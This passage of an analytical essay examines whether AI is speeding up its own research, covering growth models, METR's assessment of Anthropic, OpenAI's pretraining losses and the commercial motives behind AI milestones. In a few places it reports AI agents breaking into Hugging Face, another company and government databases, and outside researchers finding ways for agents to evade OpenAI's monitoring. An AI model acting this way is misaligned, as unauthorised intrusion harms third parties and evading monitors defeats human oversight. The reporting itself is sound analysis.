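
With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the growth rate rises with the square root of A, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last.

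| Doubling | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 48 |
| First five together | 34 | 135 |
| All doublings together | 41 | No limit |

In both columns, AI does all the research and every improvement feeds back into the work, yet progress in the right-hand column slows down forever. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, although Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. If the exponents are equal, A doubles every 12 months. Nothing real becomes infinite in month 41, because something the formula leaves out will run short before then.

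Much of the public argument mixes up these cases. In a July note on the economics paper, METR (2026) lists Musk among the people who use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to its own development. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development without people. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that speeds up even if nobody adds staff or chips.

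### When chips are scarce

Computing power is an obvious potential bottleneck. Researchers test an idea by training models with it, so even a laboratory with a million AI researchers couldn't test new ideas if it had no spare chips.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses a rule of thumb from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research effort is labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If the number of chips stays fixed while AI labour grows with A, research effort grows only as A^0.55. This cuts the exponent of A in the growth rate in the left-hand column from 0.5 to 0.05. Each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about 29 years instead of 41 months. If extra labour were useless without extra chips, L would stop growing once the chips were fully used. Each doubling would then take 1.41 times as long as the last,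 even with λ at 1.

How far labour can replace experiments therefore matters, but nobody knows the answer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They found that labour replaces computing power easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in the other, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest models.

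Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year. By Greenblatt's rule, this multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year, even without help from AI. But the growth in computing power depends on factories, power stations and investment, which don't speed up merely because a model gets better at designing experiments.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. Harris (2024), in *Summary*, lists Thorstad's main reasons for doubt: the easy discoveries come first, one slow component can hold up the rest, physical and financial limits eventually constrain growth, and intelligence grows more slowly than the underlying hardware improves.

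His main example of the first is Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles roughly every two years. From 1971 to 2014, the industry kept this up only by spending far more on research, and by one leading estimate, research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

In the model, though, these figures imply accelerating progress. Capacity doubled every two years, or about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort grew eighteenfold, a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity, which makes λ about five times β. If chips had supplied research effort in proportion to their capacity, progress would have accelerated sharply. It didn't, because people designed the chips, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers.

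When Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI objected that standard growth models can produce explosive growth despite diminishing returns, Thorstad answered that diminishing returns were one of several reasons for doubt. He said a strong argument on the other side could outweigh them, but he found the existing arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which is close to the model's assumption that L grows in proportion to A. As evidence, Chalmers noted that Alan Turing was somewhat more intelligent than most people and designed a computer, which most people have not done. Thorstad replied that this could show that the rule holds at one point, but that a singularity requires it to hold at every step.

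Nick Bostrom's argument had a different flaw. He assumed that design effort had stayed roughly constant while it doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, but the effort had not been constant. If it had been, β would be zero, and any research by AI would accelerate progress.

Thorstad's objection about hardware is stronger than the one about easy discoveries. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. But studies of chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction found that exponential growth in hardware brought only linear gains in performance. If research worked the same way, each doubling of A would add a fixed amount to L instead of doubling it, and any β above zero would eventually outweigh the growth in L.

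Whether growth looks linear depends on the units, however. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, so a steady gain in points is exponential growth in odds. To judge whether AI is speeding up its own development, we would need to measure how much research a better model gets done.

Thorstad also distinguishes accelerated growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. A singularity requires accelerating growth, but most of the measurements from 2026 can at best show accelerated growth.

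### A model that cannot change itself

Riemer and Peter object that today's models can't improve themselves, since their parameters, or weights, are fixed after training. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from what it did. To get a better model, a company has to run the training again, with new data that people have selected and tens of thousands of chips. Riemer and Peter grant that models generate training data, tune prompts and write code for the systems around them, but point out that people start all of these loops.

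This is true of a deployed model, but the loop can run through the laboratory instead. One model can write code, produce training data and test ideas for the next, which the laboratory trains and its engineers then use to develop its successor. Machine tools improved in this way in the nineteenth century. No lathe rebuilt itself, but machinists used lathes to cut the accurate screws that went into better ones. People start the training runs, but this takes them very little time, so their role matters more for control than for speed.

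Fixed weights do limit the speed in another way, because each cycle of improvement that needs a new model takes at least as long as the laboratory needs to train one. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. In the left-hand column of the table, the fifth doubling takes only three months and ends in month 34, with A at 32 times its starting value. Any faster doubling would have to come from shorter runs, such as further training of an existing model, or from better use of the same weights. The fixed-weights argument is therefore a good reason to doubt an overnight explosion, but not one that takes several years.

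### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the loop can already sustain itself. They started from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers can reach the same capability with half the computation. By one estimate, efficiency has tripled each year, and research effort has also roughly tripled each year. Each doubling of effort has therefore produced about one doubling of efficiency, which makes λ/β about 1, between the two columns of the table.

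A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For AI's acceleration of its own development to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort in turn, an increase of about 15% per point. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by only about half. AI is therefore speeding up its own development, but the effect would fade without more staff and chips.

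This conclusion depends heavily on the growth rates used. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency has risen tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. With that figure and no other changes, their formula gives a λ/β of about 2.1 and a threshold of about 7% per point, below the 9% they estimate. But effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes a chart showing the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August.

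Such spending shows how much AI a laboratory uses, but not how much progress it gets in return. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the missing figures on how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI. They also think the 9% has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even if a loop passed the threshold, it might stay above it only for a while. AI will probably help more with some parts of training than with others, and some of those parts have little room for improvement. If a program already gets half of what its chips could theoretically deliver, further optimisation can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a "growth spurt", in which progress is fast while there are improvements that are easy to check, then slows to the pace of the rest. The acceleration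 could also stay narrow, with models becoming very good at optimising algorithms and hardly better at most other work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement so far comes from METR, which had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though Anthropic did supply free use of its models.

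METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) traces the estimate to scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

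Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise since, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with the public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Attributing more of the gain to the jump leaves less to project into the future.

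METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.8 times and other causes for the rest. Those other causes probably mattered in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

In July Kwa had calculated nearly the same speed-up by a different method. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, a standard production function implies that each researcher is 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive. Under Greenblatt's rule, which also counts computing power, the overall speed-up is 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. The 2.83 depends on how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other research work, but it stays between 2.75 and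 2.91 over the range Kwa considers realistic.

The eightfold figure is the weak point. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same task, the middle of that range, each researcher is about twice as productive and the overall speed-up falls below 1.5. Code that passes tests can also be poor. METR reported in one of its *Notes* in March that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Programmers' own estimates are unreliable too, since those in the 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa and METR both rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements.

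Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the report. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the removed material. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations.

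The redactions matter most for the long-term question. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would tell us the most about λ, β and the shortage of chips. Without that analysis, the public can examine only the speed-up that has already happened.

Anthropic's public account had been more cautious than its private one. Its August report put the speed-up from AI at less than double, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review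 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR compared one year with the period before it, so its result is accelerated growth in Thorstad's sense. Mowshowitz suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But two growth rates can't show whether growth will speed up again. The public algorithm records had not sped up by August, so they don't support that forecast either.

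### OpenAI's pretraining losses

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining losses of the company's models as a possible yardstick for limits on AI development. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is the quantity that the scaling laws describe. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

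Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, excluding an internal model from the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between four and ten. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

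This is surprising because scaling laws lead us to expect the opposite. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so steady growth in computing power should reduce the loss by smaller and smaller amounts.

AI that improves its own training would explain the break, but the forum user gw offers a more ordinary explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied the ideas people had accumulated in the meantime, and then used computing power it had not yet exploited.

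At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.078 in six months, a drop that would have taken three and a half years at the old rate. A backlog of two years' progress at the old rate would not be enough to explain that. But if gw is right, the old rate was low because the large runs had failed, so the backlog could be bigger than that rate suggests. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki thinks that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. That date would be odd if the burst had already begun in February 2026.

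Part of the break could also be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about it, and that OpenAI admits its sample was small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some progress in 2024. That would make the early slope too flat and the ratio of seven too high.

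The general measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, did not change direction in 2026 when the loss did. Kinniment and colleagues used METR's index in their November report, and three of the group proposed an explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises in Swedish. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long answer to work something out. Progress in the second ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, and the balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

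Suppose the general index rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, better pretraining contributes 1 of those points and better reasoning 13, and in 2026 each contributes 7. Progress from pretraining is then seven times as fast in 2026 as in 2025, but the index rises at the same rate.

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models improved greatly. The clearest example, from Lorica, is GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Epoch AI notes that in those years companies began using more reinforcement learning, more computation for each answer and visible chains of reasoning, all within a few months.

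The METR researchers offer their explanation only as a possibility, but it can be tested. Neither index limits how many tokens a model can use. If the explanation is right, limiting models to very short answers should make the 2026 break appear in the scores as well.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the work on the 2020 scaling laws, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values loss as a research tool but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different texts, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable. But if AI were the main cause of the break in OpenAI's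 trend, we might expect an equally sharp break at Anthropic, where METR credits AI with most of the acceleration. A backlog that existed only at OpenAI would explain the difference more easily.

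## What companies gain from a milestone

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from companies that earn more if people believe it. A milestone can raise a company's share price, attract investment, bring in customers and recruits, and make politicians listen to the company when they write laws.

Hardly any of this money comes from the milestone itself, since few people would pay much for a chess match or a theorem about fluids. Investors and customers pay because they take the result as a sign of what else the company can do. That gives a company reason to present its milestones as steps on a path, whether or not they are. If the milestones are isolated, those buyers are paying for a connection that doesn't exist, as IBM's medical customers did.

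### IBM's two matches

Deep Blue was an RS/6000 SP, a computer that IBM sold to businesses, with chess chips added, so publicity for the 1997 rematch also promoted an IBM product. IBM put up $1.1 million in prize money. Its shares rose that May, but nobody can say how much of the rise was due to chess, because the American market also rose and IBM was about to split its shares two for one, which investors tend to like.

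What IBM did after the match is better evidence of its motives. It turned down Kasparov's request for a rematch and retired the machine. That makes sense for a marketing department that had just won, but not for researchers who wanted to know whether the machine was really stronger, because six games are a small sample.

Watson's television win led more directly to sales. The last episode aired on 16 February 2011, and the next day IBM announced that it would work with Nuance, a speech-recognition company, to adapt Watson for medicine. IBM set up a health division in 2015 and spent about $4 billion buying companies with medical data and software. It also put the Watson name on many products that had little in common with the quiz-show system.

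The MD Anderson Cancer Center spent $62 million on an adviser for cancer doctors based on IBM's Watson and then shelved it, according to a University of Texas audit. The audit covered the contracts and spending, not the quality of the advice. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that, according to internal IBM documents, specialists had found "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. IBM had trained the system on a small number of invented patients. In January 2022 IBM sold Watson Health's data and software to the investment firm Francisco Partners, for a little over $1 billion by press accounts.

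Watson won its quiz match fairly, but the win was a poor predictor of how it would perform in medicine. The engineers had reason to expect trouble, since Ferrucci and colleagues had seen an earlier program lose more than half its accuracy when it was moved to quiz clues. The publicity also did IBM little lasting good. Its revenue fell year on year for 22 quarters in a row, from 2012 to 2017.

Emily Bender makes a similar complaint about the term "AI", which she argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to no coherent set of technologies. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes her view that companies use the term to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". Karpf, in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026), concedes that AI "isn't vaporware" but says the label's meaning has changed. People used to say "machine learning" for what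 computers could already do and "AI" for what they couldn't do yet. Since about 2022, people have used "AI" for both, so the same term covers a spam filter and an imagined superintelligence.

That objection is fair against anyone who counts spam filters as evidence of a coming singularity, but it is weaker against the milestones of 2026, most of which came from reasoning models.

### What investors pay for

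AlexNet is the clearest case of a milestone turning into money. A few months after it won the 2012 ImageNet contest, Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever auctioned a company that consisted of the three of them and had no product. Google won with a bid of $44 million. In January 2014 it bought DeepMind, then known mainly for a program that had taught itself to play Atari games, for a reported £400 million. Google got real technical progress for its money, because DeepMind later used the techniques behind both demonstrations to build AlphaGo.

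Stock markets also react to demonstrations, and a company can lose value when its own goes wrong or another company's succeeds. In February 2023 Google advertised its chatbot Bard with an answer that contained a mistake about the James Webb telescope, and its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in a day because investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips.

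On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Whether they can is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that the effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven problems. Altman said the rumours were about Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI said the effort cost "millions of dollars" and that it would not claim the prize. It presented the result as evidence of how fast its systems were improving.

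The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached the result in 88 hours. OpenAI published the proof in ordinary mathematical language and as a machine-checked Lean proof.

A company that spends millions on a problem and then declines the $1 million prize must want something else. Curiosity may be part of it, as Altman said, but trying also makes commercial sense. For a company worth $1 trillion, a proof that costs $5 million pays for itself if it raises the company's value by 0.0005%. Share prices move by far more than that within a minute, so nobody could detect the gain. The commercial explanation is therefore believable but almost impossible to test, and it would fit nearly any result that a large AI company might announce.

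There is less evidence that milestones attract recruits. Google bought Hinton's company to get its three members. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If a reputation for leading the field persuades even one such person to stay, it is worth the price of a lot of computing time, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

### Announcing first

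OpenAI announced its gold-level score on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony. Joseph Myers, a long-standing Olympiad volunteer, wrote that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait a week so that attention would go to the pupils. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the organiser his company spoke to had asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so. Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July, and Harmonic waited until 28 July. The contest's official graders had marked DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had relied on three former medallists.

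OpenAI was not selling the model that attempted the contest problems, and said it would not release anything that strong for several months. It did have another product to sell, because GPT-5 came out on 7 August. But the contest is held every July, which explains most of the timing. OpenAI's only choice was to announce its result two days before Google, and that meant giving up the official marks that would have made its claim more convincing.

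A hasty claim did more damage in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's work on science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the online list of those problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom marked a problem as open when he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved these ten. Weil deleted his post, and Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing".

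Finding a forgotten paper is useful, and an accurate announcement would have been a modest success. The episode suggests carelessness more than deceit, because someone trying to deceive would have picked a claim that Bloom couldn't refute the same day. Commercial pressure still helps to explain the mistake, since people check good news less carefully than bad news, especially if a competitor might announce something first.

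Leaderboards give companies a less obvious way to make a model look better than it is. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Scores vary by chance, so the highest of 27 will usually overstate how good the model is. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which developers can use to train models for the kinds of question the site's users ask.

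Meta then advertised Llama 4 Maverick with the second-place score of an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version the public could download ranked around 32nd. The site's operators replied to Singh and colleagues that any developer could test models privately and that this helped users get better ones. That doesn't answer the complaint that readers saw one score without knowing how many others there had been.

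### The enzyme and the stock market

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

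Mestre thought that more human guidance than Anthropic suggested was a more likely explanation than deliberate copying, which he did not accuse anyone of. If he is right, the enzyme system is still real, but the milestone is smaller than announced. Its commercial value depends on how much Claude did without that guidance, because a drug company can buy Claude's services but not those of any biologists who told it where to look.

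In early October nobody yet knew what the enzyme system did, so checking its importance will be slow. OpenAI, a company with much the same motives, released its Navier–Stokes proof that month, and a program can check it. Suppose half of a company's results are true, and it announces nine in ten of the true ones. If errors take years to come out, it might also announce six in ten of the false ones, and an announced result would have only a 60% chance of being true. If a quick check means that it announces just one in a hundred of the false ones, that chance rises to 99%. A commercial motive therefore gives good reason to doubt a claim that is hard to check but little reason to doubt a machine-checked proof.

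Two months later, on 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. *AI's great divergence* (Basu, 2026), published that day, reported that the market would soon value the company at more than $1 trillion, alongside several claims about the pace of its research. Only two weeks earlier, METR had published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast. By Anthropic's count, Claude led fewer than 1% of the company's AI research tasks in February and more than a quarter by August, with people supervising.

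Anthropic's public estimate of the speed-up had been more cautious than its private one, which suggests that it wasn't trying to inflate its share price, even though the sequence looks convenient. Selling shares also makes exaggeration riskier, because American investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Regulators have punished even small cases. In March 2024, two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 after claiming to use AI in ways that they didn't. The figure for tasks that Claude "led" deserves more suspicion, since Anthropic decides what counts as leading.

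Basu also mentions OpenAI's statement that its models had helped the chipmaker AMD fit a year of design progress into less than five months. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a cent each, partly on condition that AMD's share price reached certain levels. So besides earning money from selling AMD the service, OpenAI would profit if investors believed the statement.

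### Fear as a sales pitch

Companies also publicise how dangerous their products are, and several critics see this as another form of advertising. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that people who warn their product could end humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. A writer for Common Dreams says that "a rogue agent doubles as a press release." Houser, in *The Other AIs* (2026), writes that a slowdown might benefit some companies, and compares the industry with arms makers and cult leaders who profited from predicting an apocalypse.

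For example, two days before Anthropic's listing, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model to reach the "High" level on its scale of risk from AI self-improvement. The company defines that level as comparable to giving every researcher another highly capable engineer. Such a safety warning would also give customers a reason to subscribe.

Fear may also give companies influence over the law. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. The next month, *Time* reported, from documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. A company that asks for regulation in general but opposes particular rules may be protecting itself, or it may think the rules are bad. The documents don't show which explanation is right in OpenAI's case.

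But Meta did not hurry to disclose a break-in by its own AI, as a company would if such incidents were good publicity. The Information reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and even critics of the industry describe Meta's own disclosure as grudging. *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'* (Salvaggio, 2026) links to a Reuters report from September in which Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, amid fears about AI safety. Basu writes that industry leaders' mixture of utopian promises and warnings has "poisoned public trust" and helped fuel a revolt against data centres.

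Anthropic suffered the most direct setback. In the spring it gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, because the model was good at finding security flaws. Techdirt described the talk around it as either "the greatest marketing hype ever or an appropriate level of caution", and probably somewhere in between. In June Anthropic released a new version, along with a more restricted model called Fable 5 for everyone else. Little more than a week later, the US government put export controls on both models after Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told it that somebody had found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic then shut off access.

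Warnings can still be profitable on balance. Anthropic warns about AI more than most companies do, and it reached the stock market at an enormous valuation. But the gains are uncertain and some of the costs are certain, so greed alone seems unlikely to explain the warnings. Newport's sceptical explanation, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, is that the laboratories sincerely believe in superintelligence and run reckless experiments in pursuit of it. Sincere believers are no more reliable than salesmen, but they make different mistakes and would probably keep making the same claims even when doing so costs them money.

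### Gebru and Bender on the summer of 2026

*Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), published in *MIT Technology Review* on 22 September 2026, makes the strongest case that the milestones are publicity. Bender and Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, review the season's news: Mythos, the break-in at Hugging Face, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and a series of mathematical results. They ask whether these were breakthroughs or marketing, and answer that the claims shrank once specialists examined them. They make separate points about mathematics, security and language.

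Critics argue, with good evidence, that OpenAI's mathematical results were less new than they looked. *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, by Howlett, examines ten results that OpenAI released around the beginning of August, with a stated computing cost of $2,000. OpenAI said in its press release that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". But two of the most exciting proofs relied on recent work by people. One, on packing balls in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions, presented as original an argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. The other answered an old question about groups, which are sets of objects that combine in an organised way, by joining ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

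OpenAI corrected the press release. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, thought the company's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit but that a "big PR machine" did not care about complete accuracy.

The objection is about credit and how surprising the results were, not whether they were correct. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both earlier papers on groups, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Although every specialist could read those papers, nobody had answered the question in the years since they appeared. Mathematicians often make progress by combining other people's ideas.

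Gebru and Bender were right about the August press release, but within weeks AI had done more than rearrange published mathematics. In October OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate answers. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

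The Navier–Stokes proof is a harder case. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked privately on closely related problems for about a year, using several companies' models. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had taken its direction from what it had heard of their work. OpenAI denied looking at their data but admitted that it could not entirely rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Altman said the two approaches appeared to be different. Whatever the answer to Buckmaster's question, the proof is correct, and OpenAI went looking for it because of a rumour about a competitor.

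InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian-language summary of the article, reports that security experts thought the break-in had more to do with OpenAI's negligence and failure to take basic precautions than with models acting on their own. Later findings support this. In METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, two outside researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when their tests began.

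The incident is evidence of both poor security and capable agents, and neither finding is a reason to discount the other. Poor security gave the agents an opportunity, but they still needed skill to break into another company. GPT-3 could have run in the same badly guarded test environment for years without doing so.

Gebru and Bender also argue that terms such as "rogue model" and "superintelligence" make a product sound superhuman and move responsibility from the company to its software. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, makes the same complaint about agents that got into Australian and US government databases. Higgins notes that OpenAI does not seem to have forbidden them to do so. If that is correct, "rogue" is the wrong word, because the agents were not disobeying OpenAI.

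The word has not worked as a legal defence so far. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on 16 November that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. The choice of words also doesn't affect what the agents can do. On 18 November OpenAI acknowledged that it still could not fully rely on its AI behaving as intended, which is embarrassing whether one calls the problem rebellion or bad engineering.

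Gebru and Bender also observe, according to InternetUA, that mathematics and programming are convenient fields for AI companies because a program can check the answers. This is their strongest point, and METR's November results support it. But it also weakens the case for treating the successes as unrelated stunts, because it gives them a common cause.

In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) argues that hype matters because it gives the industry money and power and takes decisions about AI away from the public, and that it would do so even if every claim were accurate. He would therefore regard most of this fact-checking as beside the point. His political argument may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether the milestones form a path, because true and false claims can concentrate power equally well.

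### Paying customers and withheld results

Anthropic's revenue growth suggests that milestones are not mainly for show, since customers would otherwise lose interest after trying the products. Anthropic reports that its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. Much of that comes from programmers and companies that pay by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and they can stop as soon as it disappoints them. MD Anderson, by contrast, had paid for years before it gave up on Watson.

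Revenue is imperfect evidence, because a company with plenty of investors' money can sell below cost. Publicity attracts investment, which pays for low prices, which raise sales, which bring more publicity. This cycle can last a while, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's own researchers have come to use so much AI. The company pays the full cost of that computing power and has little reason to advertise to its own staff.

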